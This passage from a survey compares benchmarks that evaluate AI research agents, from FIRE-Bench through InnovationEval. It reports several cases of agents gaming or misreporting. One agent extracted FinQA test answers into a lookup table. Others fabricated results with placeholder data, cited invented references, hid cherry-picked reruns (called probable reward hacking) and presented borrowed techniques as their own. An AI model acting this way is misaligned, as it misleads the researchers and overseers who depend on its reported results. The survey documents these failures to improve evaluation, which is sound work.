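| Analysis | Scored | Scored through the conclusion |
| Reporting | Absent, apart from a written conclusion | Absent, apart from a written conclusion |

FIRE-Bench diagnoses design errors, but the diagnosis doesn't affect the F1 score, so design counts as exercised. Its analysis grade also depends on all the earlier stages, since an agent that designs an experiment badly may interpret the data correctly and still reach the wrong answer.

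The supplied question can hint at a paper's finding or main idea. One FIRE-Bench question is whether adding more AI-generated detail to simulated people "systematically" makes the simulation less faithful, which strongly suggests that it does. Another is whether a model can reveal its reasoning without special prompts if the agent changes how the model selects its words, which includes the source paper's main idea. Both tasks are among the highest-scoring. A researcher who had to frame the question would not have these clues.

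### One published answer, which the model may remember

Both benchmarks treat the published finding as the correct answer, so an agent can lose marks because its experiment was bad or because the original result was fragile or no longer holds for the current version of a model.

FIRE-Bench's appendix gives an example from the medical task. One agent reported removing signs of race from 100 patients' notes and making five versions of each that differed only in the racial label. It found no significant differences in predicted costs or hospital stays, which contradicts the published answer. This result is weak because only 182 of the 500 responses were usable. But the design, as the agent described it, is close to the controlled comparison that Wang and colleagues say the agents consistently failed to produce.

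FIRE-Bench argues that agents rarely reach plausible conclusions that differ from the paper's. Depending on the agent, only 4.5% to 10.9% of the claims that didn't match the paper were plausible alternatives. However, a claim that contradicted the paper could be categorized as "contradictory" even if it came from a sound experiment, and that category holds 42% to 71% of the unmatched claims. Rerunning the original experiment on the same model version would show whether the published answer still holds. EXP-Bench similarly runs the original scripts and compares their output with the paper when it builds its tasks.

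Contamination creates the opposite problem, since an agent that remembers the finding can get the right answer from a poor experiment. Wang and colleagues compared tasks of the same difficulty from before and after each model's training cutoff, and found that agents did not consistently score higher on the older ones. With GPT-5, OpenHands scored 44.5 on older medium-difficulty tasks and 23.1 on newer ones, but on hard tasks it scored 22.6 on older ones and 31.0 on newer ones. Each group had between one and eight tasks, so the comparison could miss even a fairly large effect. In Cui's tests, every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after its cutoff.

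Current models may have been trained on all of FIRE-Bench's main papers. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent still has to write code, run it and draw conclusions from the output. But the F1 score depends only on the conclusions, so an agent that remembered the U-shaped curve could score well even if its own data were too noisy to show it. InquiTree's scoring partly addresses this by multiplying the credit for each conclusion by the share of the supporting results that the agent has seen, so a correct conclusion earns nothing if the agent has seen none of them.

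## MLR-Bench, AIRS-Bench and ResearchGym: suites that aim at the whole research cycle

EXP-Bench and FIRE-Bench give the agent a question that researchers have already answered. Four other suites, from 2025 and 2026, are meant to cover research from the first idea to the final result. Two, AIRS-Bench and ResearchGym, still fix the problem and the measure of success before the agent starts. The other two, MLR-Bench and ResearchArena, let the agent choose a question within a topic, but they rely on language models for much of the grading.

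### What the agent receives in each suite

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) describes its tasks as testing agents over the "full research lifecycle", whose stages it lists as hypothesis generation, implementation, experimentation and analysis. The claim is fair by that definition, but the list leaves out three of the eight stages. It begins after somebody has chosen and framed a problem and ends before anybody writes up the results.

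AIRS-Bench has 20 tasks from 17 machine learning papers. Each task specifies a problem, a dataset and a metric, and the scorer compares the agent's result with the best published one. In one task, the agent must solve math word problems from the SVAMP dataset. The metric is the share of correct answers, and the best published result is 94.2%. The agent gets the data and the scoring code, but no starting solution or information about the published method or its score. It has 24 hours on one graphics processor and submits a CSV file of answers. MLE-bench tasks have nearly the same form, but their problems come from Kaggle contests.

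Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) also describe their suite, *ResearchGym*, as a test of end-to-end research. They made its five tasks from papers that leading conferences singled out in 2025. Each task keeps the paper's datasets, its evaluation code and the older methods it used for comparison, but leaves out the new method. The agent has to invent a method that beats the older ones. The tasks have 39 sub-tasks in total, most of which test the method on another dataset or in another setting.

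*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to MLRC-Bench, sets much vaguer tasks, made from the descriptions of 201 conference workshops. A workshop is a small meeting on one theme, such as how to measure uncertainty and hallucination in large models. The agent gets the workshop's overview and list of topics, and has to produce an idea, a proposal, experiments and a paper.

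ResearchArena starts from a whole field, such as computer vision or operating system design. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds short research guidelines that advise the agent to read the newest papers first, look for gaps and check that nobody has already tried its idea. The agent must also write down a testable hypothesis and what would count against it.

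A workshop topic leaves more of the framing to the agent than a fixed metric does. Given the theme of uncertainty, one agent might ask whether a model's stated confidence predicts its errors, and another might ask whether a model's repeated answers disagree when it is wrong. Each then has to find suitable data and decide how to measure success. An agent working on SVAMP can't replace accuracy with a better measure or switch to a problem it considers more important.

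However, even a broad topic influences the choice of question. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent received only a research area and wrote five papers on questions it chose itself. In trial runs, the kind of research it did depended on the one or two sentences describing the area. A workshop description is longer and suggests specific subjects, so it probably determines the agent's question in part.

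The table applies the four marks to all four suites, based on an interpretation of their tasks and grading.

| Stage | AIRS-Bench | ResearchGym | MLR-Bench | ResearchArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem selection | Supplied | Supplied | Partly scored, within a workshop topic | Partly scored, within a field |
| Problem framing | Supplied | Supplied | Partly scored | Exercised |
| Method ideation | Exercised | Exercised, but supplied in a hint condition | Partly scored | Partly scored |
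| Experiment design | Exercised, with data and metric supplied | Exercised, with data, metric and baselines supplied | Scored through the proposal | Scored |
| Implementation | Exercised | Exercised, starting from existing code | Scored together with execution | Exercised |
| Execution | Exercised | Exercised, with completed sub-tasks counted | Scored together with implementation | Exercised |
| Analysis | Exercised | Exercised | Partly scored | Partly scored |
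| Reporting | Absent | Absent, apart from a results table | Scored | Scored |

MLR-Bench only partly scores the choice and framing of a question, because its judges rate the question and the method together as one idea. They rate each idea for consistency, clarity, novelty, feasibility and significance. Significance comes closest to a grade for the choice of question, and feasibility gives some information about the framing. But a high novelty score could reflect either the question or the method.

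Only the two suites with LLM judges grade reporting. A program can compare a file of predictions with the right answers, but it can't check whether a paper explains its method clearly or claims more than its experiments support. AIRS-Bench and ResearchGym don't require a paper, so they avoid the errors of an LLM judge.

### AIRS-Bench: agents against the best published results

Lupidi and colleagues tested 14 combinations of language model and scaffold, with at least ten runs per task. On average, 59.3% of submissions were valid. Agents beat the best published result in at least one run on four tasks and fell short of it on the other sixteen.

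To average over different metrics, AIRS-Bench measures how far each result is from a perfect one, on a logarithmic scale:

φ(*s*) = −log₁₀ |*s* − *s*ₒₚₜ|

Here *s* is the result and *s*ₒₚₜ is the best possible value, which is 1 for accuracy. The agent's score is then its position between the worst result that any agent achieved and the best published one:

score = (φ(agent) − φ(worst)) / (φ(published) − φ(worst))

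Suppose the worst accuracy is 0.50, the best published accuracy is 0.90 and an agent reaches 0.80. The three values of φ are 0.30, 1.00 and 0.70, so the agent scores (0.70 − 0.30) / (1.00 − 0.30), or about 0.57. On a linear scale it would score 0.75. The logarithm gives more weight to removing the last few errors, on the grounds that going from 99% to 99.9% is as much of an achievement as going from 90% to 99%.

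The 14 agents averaged 24.1% on this scale in February 2026. In August, *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari et al., 2026) reported an average of 68.4% for a later agent based on a fairly small open model, and 72.9% with the addition of a system that predicts which candidate solution will score well. One version of the agent scored 95.7% on SVAMP, beating the published result. It prompted an existing language model to separate the useful numbers from the distracting ones, had the model solve each problem ten times and took the most common answer.

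In March, the agent in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) had already beaten the best recorded result on 11 of the 20 tasks. It had eight processors for about 72 hours, roughly 24 times the computing time of the original tests. When the researchers read the code behind those 11 results, they found problems in five, all on language or code tasks.

The worst case was FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. The agent downloaded the dataset's public repository, extracted the test answers and built a table to look them up. It got every answer right, while the best published result was 78%. On another task, the agent trained on what was in effect the test set. The mildest concern involved two sentence-comparison tasks, for which the agent picked models that others had already trained for almost the same purpose.

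These cases show why AIRS-Bench is better described as exercising ideation than as scoring it. An agent usually needs ideas to do well, since it has no starting solution. But the scorer checks only the predictions, so the lookup table got a perfect score without any idea for how to answer financial questions, even though a grade for the idea itself would have been close to zero.

Honest successes are also weak evidence of originality. On one of the sentence tasks in the original tests, the published method fine-tuned a single language model and reached 90.5% accuracy. The agent fine-tuned two models, trained a third, simpler one to combine their outputs, and reached 93.1%. Lupidi and colleagues call this an original solution, although combining models in this way is a standard technique in prediction contests. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe the techniques behind their own six clean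 successes as "Kaggle-style" optimisation and found no fundamentally new type of model among them. The agents beat published results by choosing and combining known methods, which is useful, but a researcher might not consider that a new hypothesis.

### ResearchGym: one success in fifteen runs

In ResearchGym's main tests, an agent using GPT-5 attempted each of the five tasks three times, with up to 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. It beat the strongest older method in only one of the 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. A sub-task counts as completed if the agent produces a valid result, however poor.

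In the successful run, the agent's task was to explain which parts of a time series drive a model's prediction. The agent also did better than the paper's own method, which ResearchGym treats as the human reference solution. But this result is an average of two measures, and the agent did well on only one.

| Measure | Strongest older method | Paper's method | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First measure | 0.448 | 0.463 | 0.589 |
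| Second measure | 0.573 | 0.602 | 0.525 |

The agent's method did 31.5% better than the strongest older method on the first measure and 8.4% worse on the second. Garikaparthi and colleagues report the average, an 11.5% improvement. A researcher who cared about both measures might not prefer the agent's method.

ResearchGym's normalised scores can also mislead, because they divide the agent's result by the paper's result and ignore the baseline. One task is to teach an image classifier new categories without making it forget old ones. The strongest older method has an accuracy of 86.75%, the paper's method has 88.01%, and the agent's best run had 80.42%. The agent therefore scores 0.91 out of 1, which sounds close to expert level, but submitting the older method unchanged would have scored 0.99. On MLRC-Bench's scale, where the baseline scores 0, the same run would score about −500.

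#### Were the ideas or the engineering at fault?

Garikaparthi and colleagues tested this by describing the core idea of the missing method to the agent, without code or settings. None of the runs with this hint beat the older methods on the main measures, and the researchers conclude that execution was a bigger obstacle than ideas. In one reinforcement learning task, the agent understood that it should train a generator to produce extra practice data, but its generator never produced any, and the final result was under 2% of the original paper's.

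However, the hint seems to have helped on other tasks. The average normalised score was 0.53 with it and 0.39 without it, and the agent completed 56.2% of the sub-tasks, about twice as many as before. On three of the five tasks, the agent with the hint beat its earlier average. There were only a handful of runs, and their results varied too much to tell how much of the improvement was due to the hint, but they are consistent with both weak ideas and weak engineering holding the agent back.

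The agent's own proposals support the view that ideation was weak. Across more than 20 runs on the image classification task, it gave its methods many names, but they all added a small set of trainable weights to the model and penalised changes to whatever had mattered for earlier categories. The instructions encouraged the agent to search the literature, but it rarely did. Garikaparthi and colleagues suspect that the older methods in the folder steered it towards similar ones. If so, supplying baselines makes ideation harder to test, because the agent starts with an example of a solution. The similarity between its ideas did not directly affect its score.

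Two commercial coding agents got twice the time and money: Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, which completed 62.6% of the sub-tasks, and Claude Code with Opus 4.5, which completed 43.2%. Neither appears to have outperformed the strongest older method on any task. All of these models date from 2025, so the results don't show what current agents can do.

### MLR-Bench: a grade for each step

MLR-Bench can grade a finished paper or each of the four steps separately. The separate tests make it easier to tell which step went wrong, because an agent doesn't build on its own earlier mistakes. An agent that writes a proposal, for example, receives an idea picked at random from those that various models produced for the same topic.

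MLR-Bench tests only ideas and proposals on all 201 of its topics. It tests experiments, papers and complete projects on ten topics, which Chen and colleagues chose by hand as suitable for experiments. All ten come from one conference, and seven fall under trustworthy AI.

Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, graded the work from 1 to 10. The grades fell sharply once the work depended on real experiments:

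| Work graded | Range of average overall grades | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 7.7 to 8.1 | 201 |
| Proposals | 7.5 to 8.2 | 201 |
| Papers written from supplied experiments | 5.9 to 6.6 | 10 |
| Complete projects | 3.8 to 4.7 | 10 |

The grades for ideas barely distinguish between models. Ministral-8B, a very small model, averaged 7.7 out of 10, while the best of the much larger models averaged 8.1. Small models may have ideas that are nearly as good, but the judges may also give almost any fluent, relevant idea about an 8. MLRC-Bench's judge gave similarly generous grades.

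Complete projects failed mainly because of the experiments. In eight of the ten projects where Claude Code ran the experiments, the judges found that the results came from synthetic or placeholder data. Chen and colleagues traced one case through the logs and found that the agent had generated simulated results because it couldn't get the experiment to run. Agents invented results even when instructed not to. The papers still scored over 7 for clarity.

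#### Checking the judges against people

Chen and colleagues recruited ten people who had reviewed for major machine learning conferences. Two of them independently graded each paper on the same five criteria as the LLM judges. The researchers then compared the gaps between LLM and human scores with the gaps between the two human scores. The two sets of gaps did not differ significantly on any criterion under a Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to be larger than those in another.

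Chen and colleagues take this as support for using LLM judges instead of people. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, objects that a non-significant difference doesn't show that two things are equivalent. A small study can easily miss a real difference. The test is also easier to pass if human reviewers disagree a lot, because the LLM judge only has to agree with them as closely as they agree with each other. The reviewers graded complete papers, so the study doesn't show whether the grades for the 201 ideas are reliable.

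Human reviewers may also be the wrong standard for some of these grades. They mostly read the papers, whereas the LLM judges also inspected the code and logs, and found more invented results. The LLM judges' average soundness grade of 3.73 may well be more accurate than the human reviewers' 4.42.

Grades from different judges are hard to compare. In October, *YouRA* (2026) reported that MLR-Bench's own agent with Claude Opus 4.5 received an average overall grade of 3.62 for complete projects. The same agent with the much older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had averaged 4.70 in 2025. The newer model's grade may be lower only because *YouRA* used a different panel of four judges, who may have been stricter.

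### ResearchArena: reviewers with and without the code

ResearchArena directly tests how much a reviewer misses by reading only the paper. Zhang and colleagues gave 13 fields to the coding agents Codex (running GPT-5.4), Kimi Code (K2.5) and Claude Code (Opus 4.6). Each agent wrote three papers per field, for a total of 117.

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that reads only the paper, graded them first. It gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10 and human submissions to the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) an average of 5.42. These similar scores are weak evidence that the agent does as well as a typical human researcher, because the reviewer can hardly tell good papers from bad ones. It gave accepted ICLR papers only 0.25 points more than rejected ones, whereas human reviewers had put them 1.52 points apart.

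The three agents then reviewed all the papers, with access to the code, logs and results. Claude Code's average score fell by 0.85 points, Kimi Code's by 0.86 and Codex's by 0.42. Claude Code's lead over Codex shrank from 0.52 points to 0.09 once the reviewers could compare the papers with the work behind them.

The fall in the averages can't be attributed entirely to the code and logs, because the reviewers changed too. A cleaner test would have the same reviewers grade each paper twice, with and without those files. The agents also graded their own papers along with each other's, though all three did.

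The stronger evidence comes from people. Two of the researchers went through each paper together with its files and recorded several kinds of failure.

| Share of papers affected | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported results or methods don't match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Invented or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too few experiments to support the conclusions | 26% | 41% | 82% |
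| Experiments differ from the plan or the paper | 18% | 21% | 33% |

The first and last of these failures are hard to detect from the paper alone, because invented numbers in a table look like real ones and a reader would need to see the plan to notice a missing comparison. The third is often visible in the paper. Codex tended to describe its work openly as a small pilot study, which was honest, but its papers contained little evidence.

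Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers would have been accepted at a leading conference. They blame poor experiments more than a lack of computing power, since Codex did no better when they reran it in eight of the fields on faster processors. The models are from early 2026, and the failure rates differ so much between the three agents that they may not apply to later agents.

Zhang and colleagues limited the human check to integrity, because anyone can verify whether a number matches a log, while novelty is a matter of opinion. They left novelty and significance to the AI reviewers. ResearchArena gives agents more freedom to choose and frame a problem than the other three suites do, but only language models assessed how well the agents used that freedom.

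## Shadow evaluations and InnovationEval: long projects judged against human papers

Two studies from the second half of 2026 give agents less choice of research question than ResearchArena does, but have people assess the results. Each study gives an agent thousands of dollars' worth of computing and a problem that human researchers have recently worked on, withholds their answer, and then compares the agent's work with theirs.

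### A question from an unpublished paper

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. They take the central question of a paper that is not yet public, have an agent write its own paper on that question, and ask the original authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't have seen the original findings in its training data or on the web, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

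Some developers have tested automated research by submitting AI-written papers to conferences for blind review, but acceptance depends heavily on luck. When NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only those accepted.

The study covers two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. The first is about the personas of language models, their stable patterns of behaviour. Its question is whether researchers can split a persona into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The second is about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from the examples it was given. The agent had to design an alarm that detects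 these drops without access to the right answers for the new data, and that doesn't go off when the data change without reducing accuracy.

Both main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits, additional GPU credits, and full use of a computer with internet access. It could delegate work to subagents, including one that reviewed drafts using the NeurIPS review form and saw only the PDF. It could also consult three outside AI reviewing tools.

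The six days include a 24-hour extension, which the researchers granted because the drafts still fell short of the agents' own standard. People also fixed a bug in the scaffold and asked for a more readable rewrite, but they gave no advice specific to either question.

### Working experiments, rejected papers

The original authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
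| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

The agents overcame every technical obstacle except the scaffold bug. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced fully formatted papers. Before the runs, the researchers had asked their collaborators what would go wrong, and nine of the eleven who answered expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't fix.

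The reviewers objected to what the experiments tested. In the Personas project, the agent fine-tuned models to be formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious or technical, and treated each resulting change in the weights as the direction of the corresponding trait. It gave no principled reason for picking those five, and the results didn't hold up when it tried ten traits. It measured each trait mainly by the share of words that came from a list for that trait. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the paper, called this "potentially circular". A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words, whether or not anything deeper about its behaviour has changed.

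The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none gave a useful alarm, and concluded that the model's internals couldn't provide one. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent also proposed an alarm that uses only the model's predictions, but Nguyen found it nearly identical to published methods. The alarm's AUC for telling harmful changes from harmless ones fell from 0.76 on synthetic data to 0.60 on real data.

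The reviews were partly positive. Both reviewers noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches, and they found a few minor results interesting. In the Personas project, for example, the agent trained a model on the style of badly behaved AI systems but not on their bad behaviour, and the model did not pick up the behaviour. Africa knew of no public paper with that finding. The agents therefore began with reasonable ideas, and most of the trouble came when the first experiments gave disappointing results.

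### Five failure modes

Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures in the logs: poor judgement about what makes research publishable, uncreative responses to design flaws, too little backtracking, poor awareness of resources, and drift from instructions.

The agents showed poor judgement early on. They first tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small datasets that were synthetic or hand-picked, and discarded them when the results were weak, although such small tests could easily have missed a real effect. This left them with their least interesting ideas. Africa wrote that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

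The agents received plenty of criticism, but it didn't lead them to fix their projects. None of their self-reviews recommended acceptance, and many raised the same objections as the human experts. For example, the TabPFN agent's reviewer pointed out that failures with six hand-designed statistics didn't establish that the internals offered no advantage. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed a stronger experiment or a different approach. They also gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. In ResearchArena's tests, the same tool could hardly tell accepted conference papers from rejected ones.

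These self-reviews don't show that agents can recognise good research before they can produce it, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. The self-reviews were also too lenient, usually giving a "weak reject" where the experts saw a clear reject.

The agents reran experiments and added checks, but neither started over. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within fourteen hours, with more than 100 hours left before the original deadline. It could have started a subagent with no memory of the failed attempts and asked for a new plan. Instead, it wrote a paper about the negative result. The instructions may have contributed, because they required a paper and included no way for the agent to report that it had none worth submitting.

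The agents had more time and money than they used. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It finished the project with almost two thirds of its model credits unspent, and the TabPFN agent had 59% left. Both could check their budgets at any time. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents have learned from human writing how long work takes people, but are poor at estimating how much they themselves can do in an hour.

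Instruction drift was the most mundane failure. The agents acknowledged rules about exploration, reviews and length, but stopped following them as the days went by. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit by running onto a tenth page, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

The study's co-authors disagree about whether some of these failures came from a lack of creativity or judgement, or from the agents becoming locked into an early belief. The logs show more clearly that the agents wrote working code but chose weak experiments, drew conclusions the data didn't support and seldom revised the plan.

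### The same question with a second model

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex to check whether the scaffold was to blame. They kept the same time limit and model budget. Whenever the agent stopped early, another copy of the model reviewed its draft and told the agent to keep working.

GPT-5.6 Sol also ran experiments that were too small and made no novel contribution. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of those two days testing hypotheses and began to scale up a candidate only when little money was left. It did do better in finding real data that had changed over time, whereas the OpenClaw agents had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

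The repeat makes it less likely that OpenClaw or one company's model caused the failures. It doesn't show how common the failures are across research questions, because it reused one of the two papers.

### How much two reviews can establish

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed. Large samples would be hard to get because expert grading is slow and, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team also spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs.

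The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Africa wrote in a side comment that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", a comparison that no blind reviewer could have made. The reviewers also co-authored the evaluation, whose core team includes people known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this and have published the reviews so that others can check them.

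Bias might account for about a point on the six-point scale, but it can't easily explain the main objections. Six failed signals clearly don't rule out a seventh, and the agent's own reviewer had noticed this without knowing the human answer.

A bigger gap is that nobody asked a capable outside researcher to answer the same question in six days. The original authors had months and used far more GPU time, and the outside researcher's paper might also have been clearly rejected. The scores show that the agents fell short of what reviewers expect from a conference paper, but not how far they fell short of a human with the same resources. More time alone might not have helped the agents, though, since they left so much of what they had unused.

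### InnovationEval: matching a new training technique

Expert reviewers have to decide how much a flawed paper is worth. Owen and Bye (2026) avoid part of that problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* by choosing a question with a measurable answer. In InnovationEval, their evaluation for Epoch AI, an agent has to invent a post-training technique that beats a strong existing baseline. Post-training is the further training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text. Owen and Bye then compare the agent's improvement with the one human researchers achieved in a recent paper.

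That paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The paper was not in the training data of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither had internet access. Each could use 3,000 GPU-hours, the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 125 days. The agents had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and keep going until they succeeded or gave up.

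Only GPT-5.6 Sol improved on the baseline. On a generous reading, its method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only the part of the method within the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. For example, if the baseline solved 50% of problems and SDPO solved 60%, achieving 35% of the gain would mean solving 53.5%, and achieving 15% would mean solving 51.5%. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying methods that GPT-5.6 Sol already had access to.

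Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. That result may understate the model's ability, because Anthropic deliberately limited what Fable 5 can do in frontier AI research. Kirgis and colleagues left the model out of their study for this reason.

### Reruns and inflated novelty

Both agents overstated how well their techniques worked. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores.

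An agent that reports only its best training run can make a useless technique look like an improvement, because scores vary by chance. Suppose a technique does nothing, and scores from identical runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the mean. RE-Bench also counts the best of many attempts, but that is easier to defend there, since a script that runs quickly will usually run quickly again. A training technique is useful only if it helps the next time someone trains a model, and a lucky run isn't evidence that it will.

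The transcripts show that both agents recognised the problem and went ahead anyway. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the metrics, while GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention reruns in its write-up at all. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score is meant to measure, but they can't tell how far the agents intended to cheat.

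The write-ups also made the techniques sound newer and more important than they were. They gave detailed explanations of mechanisms that contributed little, and they barely acknowledged earlier work that the agents had drawn on in their reasoning. Few statements were false, so a reader could have found the problem only by checking the logs and testing each component separately.

In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. GPT-5.6 Sol registered hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding in its TabPFN project for the shadow evaluations, but it concealed its reruns on InnovationEval. The difference may come from the goal. InnovationEval set a number to beat, and reruns could raise the agent's score,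 whereas a reviewer who reads a whole paper may give credit for an honest negative result. This is only a guess, because it rests on one project in each setting.

### When the model already knows the answer

Owen and Bye also tested models that knew about SDPO. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out during the evaluation, and their more recent training data probably included the paper. The task should have been much easier for them because they no longer had to invent a technique. In a separate run, the researchers gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these agents matched the original result.

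GPT-6 Astra scored highest of all the models, with a method based on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It never mentioned the source, although it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique, got several negative results and abandoned it. It then presented a different change, which had little effect on the score, as its main innovation.

Owen and Bye take these runs as a sign that both having ideas and carrying them out are still bottlenecks. The Fable 5 run is the strongest evidence for the second, because the model had the complete idea and still fell short. MLRC-Bench and ResearchGym gave similar evidence with weaker agents and briefer descriptions of the human idea. However, some of the remaining gap may be due to settings that the SDPO researchers never wrote down.

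The runs don't show that ideas are unimportant. GPT-6 Astra did best while drawing on the human technique, and no agent without access to that technique achieved more than 15% of the gain. But GPT-6 Astra is also a newer model and may be better at engineering, so the comparison can't show how much of its lead came from the technique and how much from engineering ability.

"Carrying out" an idea also includes interpreting results. Fable 5.1 had to decide whether its negative results meant that SDPO didn't work or that its own implementation was faulty. If it remembered that the technique had succeeded in a published paper, it had good reason to suspect its implementation. Abandoning SDPO then looks like a mistake in analysis, similar to the shadow agents' tendency to drop hypotheses after one weak test.

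InnovationEval has so far used a single human paper, SDPO. This is a demanding standard because researchers publish the techniques that work, and the comparison leaves out human projects that used a similar budget and found nothing. An agent that achieves 15% of SDPO's gain is far behind a successful paper, but not necessarily as far behind a typical attempt. Each paper is also useful only for a short time. SDPO appeared in January 2026, and by October the newest models had been trained on data that included information about it. Owen and Bye plan to repeat the evaluation with other papers.

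### Follow-up studies set by scientists

Research on an unanswered question can't be compared with a published result or a rival paper. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead asked ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers and state what a successful one would have to establish. The 15 tasks mostly concern physics, chemistry and materials, with a few on machine learning for science. The agent receives the original paper with its code and data, a direction to pursue and the scientist's conditions for success. It must submit a new paper, its code and the logs.

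About half of the tasks have no single metric to improve. In one of these, the agent must find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails, so it has to decide which experiments would show this.

Nine agents each attempted all 15 tasks. None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check, which covers, for example, whether the numbers in the paper can be traced to the logs. GPT-6 Astra passed this check on 11 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed it. Submissions often failed because they claimed work the agent had not done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records.

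These results partly reflect strict grading. A submission fails the integrity check if it breaks a single rule, so not all 114 failures were invented studies. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, also had the best record of the nine agents, and it may have been lenient towards its own work. But the agents had all the conditions in their instructions from the start. In the logs, Lee and colleagues also found that agents checked their own work leniently and backtracked too little, as in the shadow evaluations.

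In November the startup Synthetic Sciences presented FrontierML, a set of 25 open machine learning problems, each with a 12-hour limit. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, the agent has to develop its own metrics and decide how far to trust them, and a hidden evaluation then grades the finished model or method. FrontierML therefore tests part of problem framing, which most suites supply. Claude Fable 5.2 did best of five models, with an average normalised score of 0.523, but no model reached the high-performance level on any problem.

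### Which decisions people kept

The marks below are an interpretation of the three evaluations with published accounts by their own researchers.

| Stage | Shadow evaluations | InnovationEval | Into the Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem selection | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |
| Problem framing | Mostly supplied | Supplied | Mostly supplied |
| Method ideation | Partly scored, through originality | Exercised, but supplied when the model knew the paper | Exercised |
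| Experiment design | Scored together with analysis | Exercised | Partly scored |
| Implementation | Exercised | Exercised, from existing code | Exercised, from existing code |
| Execution | Exercised | Exercised | Exercised |
| Analysis | Scored together with experiment design | Exercised, with claims checked by people | Partly scored |
| Reporting | Scored, through clarity | Required and checked, but not graded | Partly scored |

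The shadow evaluations come closest to grading an agent's judgement about evidence. The reviewers' quality grade reflects both whether the experiments suited the question and whether the conclusions followed from them, and the written reviews make clear which was at fault. InnovationEval examined the same kind of judgement by looking for reruns and borrowed ideas, and used the findings to correct the score.

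People chose the question in every case and did much of the framing. The TabPFN instructions specified what input the alarm would receive, which changes in the data it should ignore, and that the solution had to depend on something special about this type of model. The Personas instructions listed three things the agent had to deliver. This detail made the papers easier to compare with the human work, and it meant the agents did not have to discover what a useful answer would look like.

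The agents framed some new questions after their first ideas failed. The TabPFN agent stopped trying to build an alarm and instead claimed that no alarm of the required kind could exist. This new question was much harder to settle with a few experiments, and Nguyen gave the lowest grade to the agent's evidence for its claim.

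## Tests of research judgement: choosing and ranking ideas

In the shadow evaluations and InnovationEval, agents wrote working code but often chose weak experiments or gave up on ideas too soon. Several recent tests measure research judgement more directly and require little or no coding. Their designers often call this judgement "research taste", but the term covers four different abilities.

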